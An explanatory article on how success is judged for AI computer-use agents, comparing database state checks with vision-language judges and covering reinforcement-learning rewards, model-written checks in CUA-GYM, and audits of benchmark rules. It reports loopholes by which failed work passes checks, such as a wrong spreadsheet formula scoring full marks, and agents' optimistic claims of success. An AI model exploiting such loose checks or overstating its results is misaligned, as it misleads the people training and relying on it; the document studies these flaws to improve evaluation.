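# How to tell whether an AI agent completed a software task: state checks, vision-language judges and reinforcement learning

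## How success is decided for a task in interactive software

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out instructions by operating software through the screen, keyboard and mouse, and sometimes through typed commands. It may fill in a spreadsheet, change a phone's settings or reply to an email. After each attempt, a person or a program has to decide whether the agent did what the user asked. Researchers need that verdict to compare agents, and developers need it to train them.

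An *evaluator* is any code, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. People are slow, and training requires verdicts on many thousands of attempts, so most verdicts come from two kinds of automatic evaluator. A *state check* is code that inspects the system after the attempt, such as the rows of a database, the contents of a file or the value of a setting. A *VLM judge* is a vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text) that judges the attempt from the instruction and some record of what happened. The two kinds typically make different errors, and one small calendar task can show most of them.

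### The three parts of a task

A task in interactive software needs an instruction in plain language, a starting state that developers can restore, and a rule for success. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, a system that generates such tasks for training, write these three parts as a tuple (t, s, r), in which r turns the state of the software into a score between 0 and 1. A short configuration file often holds all three. For example, the task files of *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) contain an instruction, a "config" entry that launches programs and downloads files, and an "evaluator" entry that names the function to run at the end.

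Suppose an agent is told to "move Thursday's 2 pm meeting with Dana to 3 pm". The meeting lasts ninety minutes, and the calendar app stores its events in a database on the device. The week also contains a dozen other events, so that the agent can pick the wrong one. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024), a suite of 116 tasks across 20 Android apps, adds "noise" events to its calendar for the same purpose.

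Every attempt at a task has to begin from the same state, but each attempt changes that state. After an agent moves the 2 pm meeting, for example, the next attempt would find no meeting at 2 pm. Developers therefore run the software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire state they can save and restore. *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers five operating systems, reverts to a saved snapshot on Linux, clones a baseline machine on macOS and resets Android through its debugging tools. *LegacyWorld* (2026) starts a fresh Windows machine for every run and discards all changes afterwards. The date also has to be reset, because a task that mentions "Thursday" depends on it. Rawles and colleagues set their device's clock to 15 October 2023 at the start of each task, which would put Dana's meeting on the 19th.

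This method is hard to use on real websites. Wang and colleagues cite logins, rate limits and data that outsiders cannot reset, and they built 94 imitation web applications to avoid these obstacles.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, gives an agent 1 at the end of an attempt that meets the objective, a fraction for partial success and 0 otherwise. An agent also earns credit for correctly declaring a task impossible. Many earlier tests instead compared the agent's actions with a recorded human demonstration, which penalised legitimate alternatives. For example, a user can move Dana's meeting by dragging it to its new slot or by opening it and typing a new time, and a rule that checks the result accepts both.

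### How training uses the verdict

Reinforcement learning improves an agent by trial and error. The agent's *policy* is the probability it currently gives to each possible next action. The training program restores the starting state and lets the agent attempt the task several times. The attempts differ because the policy is partly random. Each attempt produces a *trajectory*, an ordered record of its screenshots, actions and any written reasoning. The evaluator gives each attempt a number, the *reward*, and the program adjusts the model to make the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely and those in lower-scoring attempts less likely. The program repeats this process over thousands of tasks.

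"Better" here usually means better than the other attempts at the same task. Wang and colleagues compute for attempt *i* the quantity

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts at moving the meeting pass, then μ is 0.25 and σ about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58, and these numbers set the direction and strength of the adjustment. Two further terms keep a single update small and hold the policy near a reference model. If all eight attempts receive the same reward, every A_i is zero and the task adds no push in either direction.

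This formula uses only the rewards. If the evaluator wrongly accepts one of the six failures, three attempts count as successes and each gets +1.29, so training reinforces the faulty attempt exactly as much as the two good ones. The harm to learning depends on how often this happens and whether the same fault is rewarded each time.

### A state check for the meeting

In pseudocode, a state check for the example might look like this:

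```
before = all rows of the events table, saved when the task starts
after  = all rows of the events table, read when the attempt ends

old = the row in before where title contains "Dana"
                          and start = to_utc(Thursday 14:00)
new = the rows in after where title contains "Dana"
                          and start = to_utc(Thursday 15:00)

accept if  new holds exactly one row
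      and  (after without new) equals (before without old)
otherwise reject
```

The comparison in the last condition fails if the agent creates a second event at 3 pm and leaves the original at 2 pm, because the original is still in the table even though there is one row in `new`. It also fails if the agent moves the meeting correctly but deletes the dentist's appointment. The evaluator needs a copy of the data from before the attempt, and *LegacyWorld* records one before every run. The comparison has to leave out columns that change whenever anybody opens an event, so Wang and colleagues hide fields such as the time of last viewing.

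This check can still pass a wrong result. An agent could drag only the top edge of the meeting from 2 pm to 3 pm, which would cut it from ninety minutes to thirty. The check would pass because the start time is right, there is one matching row, and nothing else has changed. One more line would catch the error, if the check's author thinks to add it. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the data company Scale AI, lists this first among the weaknesses of programmatic checks: they miss whatever their authors did not write them to test.

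It is just as easy to write a check that rejects correct work. Many applications store times in UTC, the international reference time, and convert them for display. In New York in October, 3 pm is 19:00 UTC. If the check's author forgets the conversion in the line for `new`, the check compares 15:00 with the stored 19:00 and rejects every correct attempt. It would also accept an agent that moved the meeting to 11 am, which is 15:00 UTC.

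The result can also depend on what the evaluator does between the end of the attempt and the reading of the data. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, sends Adobe Illustrator a command to save the open drawing before inspecting the file, so an agent that never saved its work can pass. The same attempt would fail a check that reads the file as the agent left it. Either choice is defensible, since instructions seldom mention saving, but agents trained under different rules will learn different habits.

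### What a VLM judge receives

A VLM judge works from all or part of the trajectory. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) includes the prompt for its judge, CUAJudge. The model receives the task, a list of key points that define success, the first and last screenshots, some frames from in between and the action history. It is instructed to compare the first and last screenshots side by side, then go through the key points one at a time. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler judge as one of their baselines, which gives a one-word answer based on the instruction and the final screenshot.

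For the meeting, a judge of the fuller sort would receive roughly the following:

- the instruction;
- a screenshot of the week, with Dana's meeting at 2 pm;
- a few frames of the editing form, one of them with "3:00 PM" in the start field;
- a log of clicks and keystrokes;
- the agent's closing message, perhaps "I have moved your meeting with Dana to 3 pm";
- a final screenshot.

The judge gets only pictures of the interface and records of what the agent did and claimed, so it doesn't see the database row.

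Now suppose the agent types the new time and stops without pressing Save. The form shows 3:00 PM, the log shows the right keystrokes, and the message reports success, but the calendar still has the meeting at 2:00 PM. This is a *false success*, a failed attempt whose record looks like that of a completed task. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes real examples: a spreadsheet with the correct formula that the agent closes before saving, an edited image that it never exports, and a browser bookmark that does not persist. Each looks correct frame by frame but fails the benchmark's state check.

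A judge can miss the duplicate event for a different reason. If the final screenshot shows only the details page of the new 3 pm event, the leftover 2 pm copy isn't visible. Sun and colleagues report a similar case on a phone, where the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Their VLM judge and a state check that a model had written for the task both passed the attempt, presumably because neither counted the videos.

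Judges also reject tasks that the agent completed. For example, an agent may move a meeting, save the change and return to the home screen, so a judge that receives only the last screenshot can't see the result. *WindowsWorld* (2026) compared its judge with human annotators and traced most disagreements to similar visibility problems. The judge accepted failed tasks when a window covered the true state, and rejected completed ones when the result appeared briefly and then dropped out of view because the agent minimised or switched a window.

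The judge has the advantage in one of the cases above. The meeting that shrank to thirty minutes is visibly shorter on the screen, and a judge may well notice without being told to look. A judge also needs no task-specific code, so the same one can evaluate tasks in both calendars and image editors.

### The main forms of state check

If an application keeps its records in a database, the check can be a query, as in the calendar example. Rawles and colleagues verify that an agent sent a text message by searching the phone's message database for a row with the right number and text. Such a query needs access to the application's private storage, which ordinary programs on a phone do not have, and whoever writes it must know how the tables are laid out. A web application's records are on a server, so Wang and colleagues give their imitation applications an address from which a check can fetch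 the initial state, the current state and a list of the differences.

For documents, images and drawings, the evaluator fetches the agent's saved file and compares it with a reference file or tests specific properties. This requires software that can parse the file's format. But the spreadsheet library in Wang and colleagues' pipeline returns the text of a formula, such as "=SUM(A1:A10)", where a person would expect the total. It can return the total instead, but only if a spreadsheet program has opened the file at least once. Xie and colleagues sometimes had to use reverse engineering, for example to decrypt account information in the mail program Thunderbird.

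A third form of check reads a setting or the structure of the interface. In one *Windows Agent Arena* task, the agent must make the media player VLC save its recordings to the Desktop, and the evaluator looks up the folder in VLC's configuration file. When a result has no convenient stored value, a check can read the interface instead. Operating systems expose a window's buttons, fields and text in machine-readable form, mainly for screen readers, and browsers hold a similar description of each page. *AndroidLab* (2024) decides completion from the phone's XML description of the screen. Rawles and colleagues prefer stored data but use screen elements when necessary, as with a timer that the agent must set without starting. Checks that read the interface need the application to be open on the right page, and they are only as reliable as the labels on the application's elements.

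Some tasks, such as "When is my meeting with Dana?", require an answer and change nothing in the software, so the evaluator compares the agent's reply with the correct answer. This comparison needs no access to the machine after the attempt, but the correct answer has to be known and has to stay correct. Rawles and colleagues calculate it from the data they put into the app, and they exclude random events that would alter it. They also specify the format in the question ("as a single integer"), because a string comparison would otherwise reject "three" when the correct answer is "3". For facts that change daily, such as a paper's citation count, Xie and colleagues fetch the current value during evaluation.

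### Why designers prefer the state to the screen

Rawles and colleagues argue for checking system state because it is accurate and durable. The check reads the data through the same mechanisms that the application uses, and it still works when a redesign moves the buttons. A function that tests whether a file exists also works for a file manager, a note-taking app and a media player. A user who asks for a 3 pm meeting wants it to be in the calendar when she opens it tomorrow. That depends on the database row, and a screenshot is only evidence, sometimes poor, of what the row contains.

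Programmatic checks also have the advantage of being repeatable, because ordinary code returns the same verdict every time it is given the same state. Shi and colleagues gave their own production judge three byte-identical copies of one piece of work and got scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the programmatic check scored all three alike. In training, such variation makes identical attempts look better or worse than one another.

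An agent's claims about its work also don't affect a state check. The code for the calendar task, for example, never reads the agent's closing message. Many VLM judges do read it, and *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* finds that agents' reports are often optimistic, for instance claiming a successful click when the screen shows that it missed. However, an agent can still pass a carelessly written state check without doing the task.

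Checking the end result also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot tell a clean edit from a destructive sequence of actions that leads to the same final state. For example, an agent that deleted Dana's meeting and made a new one at 3 pm could pass the calendar check even if the deletion sent Dana a cancellation notice. Writing good checks by hand also takes hours of expert work per task.

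Some tasks have no state to check, or none that the evaluator can reach. For "Make this slide easier to read", no row or setting shows whether the agent succeeded. *RecreationWorld* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild existing applications, uses code to check text, stored values and the state of buttons, uses a VLM to judge rendered appearance, and reports the two scores separately. In other cases the state is on someone else's server. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that require no login and keep their data on the device, so high scores on their suite are weak evidence of performance on banking or airline sites. Some requirements also concern how the agent behaves along the way. If the user adds "ask me before you change anything", the events table will look the same whether or not the agent asked. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) notes that the evidence for a requirement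 may be in an earlier action, a final file, or a state visible only inside an application, and it gives its model-based evaluator tools to check all three.

### Counting the errors

To measure an evaluator, researchers compare its verdicts with a reference that they treat as the truth, usually human labels or a benchmark's official state check. Errors in the reference then distort every figure derived from it. Suppose that an agent makes 100 attempts at calendar tasks, of which 40 truly succeed:

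| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Attempt failed | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of failed attempts that the evaluator accepts, here 9 of 60, or 15%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of successful attempts that it rejects, 4 of 40, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, 36 of 45, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of successful attempts that the evaluator accepts, 36 of 40, or 90%. It always equals one minus the false-negative rate.

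Precision depends on the agent as well as on the evaluator. If both error rates stay the same but a weaker agent succeeds in only 100 of 1,000 attempts, the evaluator accepts 90 of the successes and 135 of the 900 failures. Its precision falls to 40%, so more than half of the attempts that training would reward are failures. Measurements by Sun and colleagues show a similar effect. Their simple VLM judge had similar false-positive rates on *OSWorld* (27.9%) and on a set of tasks in scientific software (24.8%), but its precision was 68.2% on *OSWorld* and 42.9% on the scientific tasks. Lower recall on the scientific tasks explains part of the gap, but most of it comes from the agent, which succeeded in 44.3% of the *OSWorld* tasks and only 23.7% of the scientific ones.

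## Engineering records of writing state checks

How often a state check makes these errors depends largely on the work that goes into writing it. Several research groups have published records of that work, first for handwritten checks and more recently for checks written by language models.

### 369 tasks by hand

Nine computer science students spent more than three months building the 369 tasks of *OSWorld*. Xie and colleagues estimate that the work took about 1,800 hours: 650 on the 268 tasks that use one application, 750 on the 101 that use several, and 400 on double-checking. Before double-checking, a single-application task took about 2.4 hours on average and a multi-application task about 7.4. Double-checking brought the overall average to 4.9 hours per task. They estimate that about one of those hours went to preparing the starting state and about two to writing and examining the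 check.

Each task's configuration file combines two kinds of function. A *getter* fetches part of the final state, such as a modified file or the text in a window. An *evaluation function* then checks that part to determine whether the agent succeeded. The students kept both kinds in a shared library and wrote a new function only when the library had nothing suitable. They still needed 134 evaluation functions, or one for every 2.8 tasks.

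In one example, the agent has to delete Amazon's cookies, which are small records that the site stores in the browser, for instance to keep a user logged in. When the agent stops, the system first runs any clean-up steps in the task file, such as saving a document or reopening an application. A getter then copies the cookie data out of the virtual machine, and an evaluation function passes the agent if the data contains no Amazon cookies.

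If this check confirms only that Amazon's cookies are gone, it will accept an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser and logged the user out of other sites. If it also requires the other cookies to stay unchanged, it may reject correct work, because open web pages add and renew cookies on their own.

Some applications do not let an outside program read their state, so Xie and colleagues had to prepare them in advance. They opened debugging connections into Chrome and the media player VLC and wrote extensions for the code editor VS Code. After the first version of a check was ready, two authors who had not worked on the task tried to complete it, and different people revised the check three times. The team still expected some wrong verdicts and suggested that future work include deliberate attempts to fool the checks.

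Other benchmarks needed less code per task. Xie and colleagues count only five evaluation functions for the 812 tasks in *WebArena*, which tests agents on copies of websites. Its tasks come from 241 templates, so one function can serve many tasks with different parameters. *AndroidWorld* also reuses code where several apps store the same kind of data. Desktop software allows less reuse because a spreadsheet, a drawing and a mail account each have their own format.

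### Fifteen months of use

XLANG Lab, which maintains *OSWorld*, later had to repair much of it. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that over 300 pieces of feedback arrived in the 15 months after release, despite four rounds of checks before release and hundreds of hours of maintenance since. Many came from companies testing their own agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. About ten people then spent roughly two months verifying the reports and fixing the faults. At 160 hours a month for full-time work, the repair took 3,200 hours if they worked full time and 1,600 if they worked half time, compared with 1,800 for creating the original tasks.

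Many of the faults came from live websites. Some sites blocked the agent as a bot, and some changed their page structure, which broke the functions that read their pages. Speedtest.net removed the export button that one task depended on. Tasks about future bookings stopped working when the dates passed. XLANG Lab rewrote some checks to read the page's URL instead of its contents, replaced a few heavily protected sites with similar ones, and marked the tasks most likely to break again.

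Other faults were in the starting state. One task asked the agent to copy a screenshot to "where my cursor is located" in a document. The setup script pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line, but this worked only if the word processor had finished loading. If it hadn't, the cursor started in the wrong place, and an agent that followed the instruction correctly could fail.

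The largest number of published examples concern correct work that the authors did not foresee:

- One instruction asked the agent to join two data files without saying what to do with the second header row.
- Another asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the check had to allow for either treatment of the empty line between them.
- Some checks rejected a spreadsheet formula that was different from the reference but equivalent to it.
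- The authors had marked a task about changing the background of VS Code as impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension.

The VS Code error is particularly bad for training. Because the task was labelled impossible, an agent that gave up would have scored 1 and an agent that found the extension would have scored 0.

XLANG Lab usually changed the check rather than the instruction, so that scores would stay comparable. Many of the changes made checks more tolerant. For example, colours now only have to fall within a range, and a missing dollar sign no longer matters if the number is right. Each loosened check may also pass some failed attempts.

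The feedback probably covers wrong rejections more fully than wrong acceptances, because a company has a reason to complain when its agent loses points for correct work but not when it gains points for a failure. XLANG Lab also found that most people who discovered a problem had no incentive to report it, and that some changed the tasks in their own copies instead.

### The labour for a training set

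A benchmark can be useful with a few hundred tasks, but training calls for thousands. Wang and colleagues write that creating one task by hand, with its starting state and its check, takes hours of expert effort. The *OSWorld* records allow a rough estimate for 10,000 tasks, counting 1,800 hours as one person's working year:

| Work included | Hours per task | Hours for 10,000 tasks | Person-years |
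|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state and check only | 3 | 30,000 | 17 |
| All work before release | 4.9 | 49,000 | 27 |
| All work before release, plus later repair at the half-time estimate | 9.2 | 92,000 | 51 |

These figures are based on the ten-thousandth task costing as much as the first. A team that kept adding tasks for the same applications would reuse more of its code and need less time. But several companies ran *OSWorld* and reported its faults for free, which is unlikely to happen with a private training set.

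### A pipeline in which models write the checks

Wang and colleagues used language models for this work. A model first writes an instruction and a longer text, called the context, that the trained agent never sees. The context describes what must exist at the start and what the correct result looks like, with specific values where possible. To cover an application evenly, the model draws on a tree of the application's features. The tree for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc has 147 end points. The researchers prompt the model to name the goal and leave the method open.

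A coordinating model then starts two virtual machines. A second model, the Generator, writes one script that creates the starting state on the first machine and another that creates the finished state on the second. No agent has attempted the task yet. The finished state is what the machine should look like after a perfect attempt.

A third model, the Discriminator, writes the check. It works in a separate directory and cannot open the Generator's scripts. It receives the instruction, the context and some notes on the application, and it can read the state of both machines. It splits the task into parts and writes a script that gives points for each, up to a total of 1.

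The pipeline then runs the check on both machines and accepts the task if five conditions hold:

1. The script for the starting state ran without an error.
2. The script for the finished state ran without an error.
3. The check gives the finished state exactly 1.0.
4. The check gives the starting state exactly 0.0.
5. The check contains none of six forbidden patterns, such as awarding points because a file exists without looking inside it.

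If a condition fails, the Discriminator writes a report and the Generator revises its scripts. After five unsuccessful rounds, the pipeline discards the task. Wang and colleagues describe one task that required the agent to add an "Optimistic" and a "Pessimistic" scenario to a workbook. The Generator had put the pessimistic numbers into both, so the finished state scored only 0.65. The Discriminator's report listed the right numbers, and the task passed in the second round.

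### Why the builder of the finished state should not write the check

Wang and colleagues argue that if one model both builds the finished state and writes the check, the check tends to test how the model built that state rather than whether the task was completed.

In the calendar task, a model might build the finished state by deleting Dana's meeting and inserting a new one at 3 pm, which the database numbers 501. If the same model writes the check, it may look for event 501 at 3 pm. The starting state then scores 0 and the finished state scores 1, as required, but an agent that drags the meeting to 3 pm fails because the meeting keeps its old event number. A model that has not read the script is more likely to work from the instruction and look for a meeting with Dana at 3 pm.

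In early versions of the pipeline, the Discriminator could read the Generator's scripts, and it sometimes wrote checks that tested nothing. One check set a variable called "chart_verified" to true and then awarded half a point because the variable was true. Separating the two removes one cause of such checks, and the search for forbidden patterns catches some of those that remain.

The separation is only partial, however. Both roles read the same context and notes, so a mistake in either source can affect both. By default, they also use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may misread an ambiguous instruction the same way twice. When the finished state scores less than 1.0, the Generator's instructions are to change that state to match what the check expects. If the check is wrong, the state and the check can then agree on a wrong answer.

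### What two test states cannot show

The five conditions test each check on only two states, one with the task undone and one with it done perfectly. Most failed attempts by a real agent leave a state between these two. A check that Wang and colleagues present as representative shows how such an attempt can pass.

The task is to "pad employee IDs with leading zeros so they are always 5 digits using TEXT". TEXT is a spreadsheet function, and the correct formula for the first employee is `=TEXT(A2,"00000")`, which turns 42 into 00042. The check presses Ctrl+S to save the agent's work, opens the file and reads the five formulas. In simplified form, it applies these tests:

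```
0.4 points   B2 starts with =TEXT(  and contains 00000 and A2
0.3 points   B3 to B6 each start with =TEXT(  and contain 00000
0.3 points   each formula contains the name of its cell in column A
```

The check scores an empty column 0 and the correct formulas 1, so it meets the conditions. But it also accepts a format with six zeros, because six zeros in a row contain five. An agent that fills the column with formulas like `=TEXT(A2,"000000")` gets full marks, even though 42 becomes 000042 instead of 00042.

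The check also penalises correct work. A careful user might write `=IF(A2="","",TEXT(A2,"00000"))`, which gives the same result for every employee and leaves the cell blank if there is no ID. Since this formula doesn't begin with TEXT, it earns only the 0.3 points for using the right cells.

A longer example has similar faults. The agent has to copy 50 expenses from a PDF into a spreadsheet and colour yellow any row where two amounts disagree. There are six such rows. The check awards full points for the colouring if exactly six rows are yellow, even if they are the wrong six. It also reads only the fill colour of the cells themselves, so an agent that used conditional formatting, which colours cells by a rule, would get no points for the colouring even if the right rows appeared yellow on screen.

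The conditions also do little to ensure that a check protects the rest of the user's data. In the calendar task, the dentist's appointment is intact in both the starting and finished states, so a check that ignores it still scores both correctly. The Discriminator's prompt also forbids awarding points for anything that was already true at the start. A check can still return 0 when the agent breaks something that was true at the start, but none of the five conditions tests whether it does so. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some overly loose checks may survive the process.

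### Votes, trial runs and cost

Two filters check for problems the loop misses. In the first, models from several families review each task and vote on it. They may reword the instruction, but they must reject the task if the starting state or the check would have to change. This filter removed about 3,100 tasks.

In the second filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each task several times. The state check and a VLM judge both score every attempt, with the judge looking at the final screenshot and a list of criteria. If both always give 0, the pipeline removes the task as probably unsolvable. If their average scores differ by more than a set amount, the pipeline sends the check back to the Discriminator. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks.

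Trial runs are a better test than the two prepared states because they include mistakes that an agent really makes. But comparing averages can miss disagreements between the check and the judge. If the check accepts only the first of two attempts and the judge accepts only the second, both averages are 0.5 and the task looks sound, even though they disagreed on both attempts. The filter can also miss an error that the check and the judge share.

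The filters rejected 12% of about 36,500 tasks (the removed tasks plus the 32,112 that remain). These figures exclude tasks that had already failed all five rounds of the loop. Wang and colleagues call the remaining tasks "verified", which here means that they passed these automatic stages. Agents trained on a sample of these tasks improved on *OSWorld-Verified*. This is some evidence that most of the checks are usable, but it doesn't measure the checks' error rate.

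The reported cost per accepted task is $0.11 for the language models and $0.32 for the virtual machines, which run for about 45 minutes. Running the check on the two machines takes 15 of those minutes, mainly because documents have to be rendered again. The whole set cost about $13,800 at $0.43 per task. Paying a person for 4.9 hours at an assumed $30 an hour would cost $147 per task, over 300 times as much.

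The real cost gap is smaller, because the $0.11 covers only about 15,000 tokens, the word fragments by which model providers charge. Wang and colleagues estimate that one long attempt by an agent can fill around 200,000, so the figure can hardly include the trial runs. It also leaves out the researchers' time. For each application, the pipeline needs notes on errors that would otherwise recur, and the file for LibreOffice Calc lists twelve. For example, the setting `showDropDown=False` makes a drop-down menu appear, and a script can define a filter on a table without hiding any rows. A model wrote the first draft of these notes, but many entries record specific debugging episodes during development.

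### Software built to expose its state

The 32,112 tasks cover 110 environments, 16 of them desktop applications and 94 imitation websites. Judging by the breakdown by domain, most of the tasks are desktop work and only about one in seven involves a website.

Wang and colleagues also had models build the websites. One model researched the real product and wrote a specification, another wrote the code, and a third clicked through every interactive element and reported faults until no serious ones remained. All the sites have the same interface for scripts. One command loads a starting state, so a mail program can open with an empty inbox or with hundreds of unread messages. Another returns the current state and everything that has changed. Each attempt has its own session number, so many agents can use one site at the same time without affecting each other.

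Such sites remove much of the work that the *OSWorld* team had to do on checks. Nobody has to decrypt a file or guess how a company stores its data, and the site doesn't change unless its developers change it. Wang and colleagues describe other projects that make state readable in different ways. *GUI-Genesis* writes a separate small web application for each of its 969 mobile tasks. *InfiniteWeb*, with 600 tasks, uses test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before the code that has to pass them. *AutoWebWorld* defines each site as a fixed list of states and permitted moves between them, so a check only has to look up the current state.

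*Gym-Anything* instead uses a VLM judge with a checklist, so it doesn't need readable state. It covers 193 desktop environments, more than any of the others.

A site's own records can also show how an agent reached its result. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) uses copies of five websites, including LinkedIn and Shopify, each with a frozen clock and the same starting state every time. Its check reads the database and an audit log of events in the application, and ignores what the agent wrote. In the copy of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, the agent sometimes placed the correct order and then placed another. If an agent replaced Dana's meeting with a new one, a log of this kind would also record the deletion. The calendar check would accept the replacement because it reads only the meeting's title and start time. The environments are proprietary, so outsiders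 cannot inspect the checks.

Imitation sites leave out much of what makes real ones difficult. Wang and colleagues' versions have no login, real payments, network delays, request limits or rare server errors. Where a feature depends on one of these, the site gives a fixed response instead. The Slack copy doesn't show who is online and has no rules set by an administrator. Half of the sites store at most five kinds of record, and the Shopify store in one printed example sells four products.

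These omissions limit what an agent can learn and what a check can test. On a real site, the agent may press Save and get an error because its login has expired. An agent trained only on the copies never has to notice such an error or log in again, and no check there can reward it for doing so.

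## Audits of state checks

If a state check contains a mistake, such as the forgotten time-zone conversion in the calendar example, it gives the same wrong verdict every time it grades the same result. The records of *OSWorld* and *CUA-GYM* show how such mistakes get into checks, but not how often the finished checks are wrong. To measure that, auditors either compare a check's verdicts with human judgments of the same attempts or run the check on work they have deliberately spoiled.

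### Expert labels for 1,302 web attempts

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, compared the verdicts of five web benchmarks' rules with expert judgments. They ran four agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 351 tasks and collected 1,302 trajectories. Six experts on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and could open the website if the screenshots weren't enough. For each trajectory, they recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it repeated itself without making progress. A second annotator relabelled one agent's attempts at *WebArena* and agreed with the original labels for success in 89.3% of cases.

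On the 1,106 attempts reserved for testing, the benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. Together with the success rates that Lù and colleagues report for each benchmark, these percentages imply the following counts:

| | Rules accept | Rules reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say success | 165 | 130 | 295 |
| Experts say failure | 32 | 779 | 811 |
| Total | 197 | 909 | 1,106 |

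The rules therefore accepted only 4% of the failed attempts but rejected 44% of the successful ones.

Lù and colleagues also tested twelve judges, each a language model combined with a way of presenting the attempt. Some were given the final screenshot and others a text description of the page. The judges' precision ranged from 52.5% to 69.8% and their recall from 71.5% to 89.8%. GPT-4o with the text description was the most precise, and the next table compares it with the rules.

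| Benchmark | Successes (experts) | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | GPT-4o judge: precision | GPT-4o judge: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 37 | 100.0% | 91.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| VisualWebArena | 79 | 85.2% | 58.2% | 63.0% | 86.1% |
| WebArena | 119 | 79.0% | 53.8% | 70.2% | 89.1% |
| WorkArena++ | 52 | 83.3% | 38.5% | 63.0% | 55.8% |
| AssistantBench | 8 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 87.5% |
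| All | 295 | 83.8% | 55.9% | 69.8% | 83.1% |

Many of the wrong rejections come from comparing text too literally. One *WebArena* question is about which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine, and its rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so an agent that named the park in a full sentence failed. *AssistantBench*, which consists of questions about the live web, also compares answers with a reference, and its rules accepted only one of eight successes.

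The rules did best on *WorkArena*, which has basic tasks on the business platform ServiceNow and checks the platform's records and fields. But they missed more than 60% of the successes on *WorkArena++*, which uses the same platform for tasks with several parts, so reading records does not by itself make a check reliable. This may be because longer tasks give a check more places to reject a harmless variation.

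The judges made different mistakes. In one *VisualWebArena* task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal and stopped without buying it, but the judge credited it with a purchase. In another, the user wanted a product in the second row, but the agent opened the second product in the first row. The agent described it as the right product, and the judge accepted that description.

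The rules underrated some agents more than others and so ranked them in the wrong order. The experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 31.3% of its attempts and Qwen2.5-VL in 22.3%, but their success rates under the rules were 16.3% and 19.5%, so a developer who relied on the rules would have chosen the weaker agent.

### Newer judges on the same data

Judges have since become stricter. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built WebJudge, which selects key screenshots and judges the attempt from those and the list of actions. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, it reached a precision of 82.0% on *AgentRewardBench*, close to that of the rules, but it also rejected many successful attempts. On the three largest benchmarks, its estimates of the agents' success rates were off by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 for the rules. For GPT-4o on *WorkArena++*, the success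 rate was 18.4% according to the experts, 4.6% according to the rules and 3.5% according to WebJudge.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests newer models. Generative judges, which write out their verdict, had a precision of 77–89% and a recall of 35–65%. The paper also tests "decision models", which return a score, so the user can choose how high an attempt must score to pass. At a threshold of 0.5, the decision model Kev-4B had a precision of 65.3% and a recall of 88.0%, much like the judges of 2025. Jev 1.14 had a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 53.3%, almost the same balance as the benchmarks' rules. Small differences between these models mean little because the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for Kev-4B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 67.9–81.1%.

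Some judges now match the rules' precision on this data, but the ones that do also miss many successes.

All these figures depend on the experts' labels, some of which may be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that another expert reviewed 30 of the attempts labelled as successes and disagreed with eight. In one of the eight, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent had opened one that showed a phone screenshot. If the same share of all 295 successes were really failures, and the rules had correctly rejected every one of those, the rules' recall would rise from 56% to about 76%. Even in this case, which is the most favourable for the rules, they would miss almost one success in four. The estimate relies on one person's view of a small sample.

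### A second look at recorded failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers. Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these cases, the agent had completed the task but the check had rejected it. In the other seven, the task was broken. One, for example, asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

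Of the 57 sampled failures from *OSWorld-Verified*, the version that XLANG Lab had already repaired, eight were valid solutions that the checks didn't recognise. The auditors found no wrong rejections among 24 *WorkArena* failures and five (22%) among 23 *WebArena* failures. The earlier expert labels imply a similar rate for *WebArena*, with 55 wrong rejections out of 229 (24%). Dong and colleagues took their web attempts from *AgentRewardBench*, so both *WebArena* figures come from the same collection of attempts.

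The figures of 15% and 24% are not directly comparable with a recall of 56%, because they have different denominators. In the counts above, the 130 wrong rejections are 14% of all rejections, which is the error rate someone would find by reading through the agents' failures. They are also 44% of the work the agents did correctly, so an agent in training would lose its reward for almost half of its correct work.

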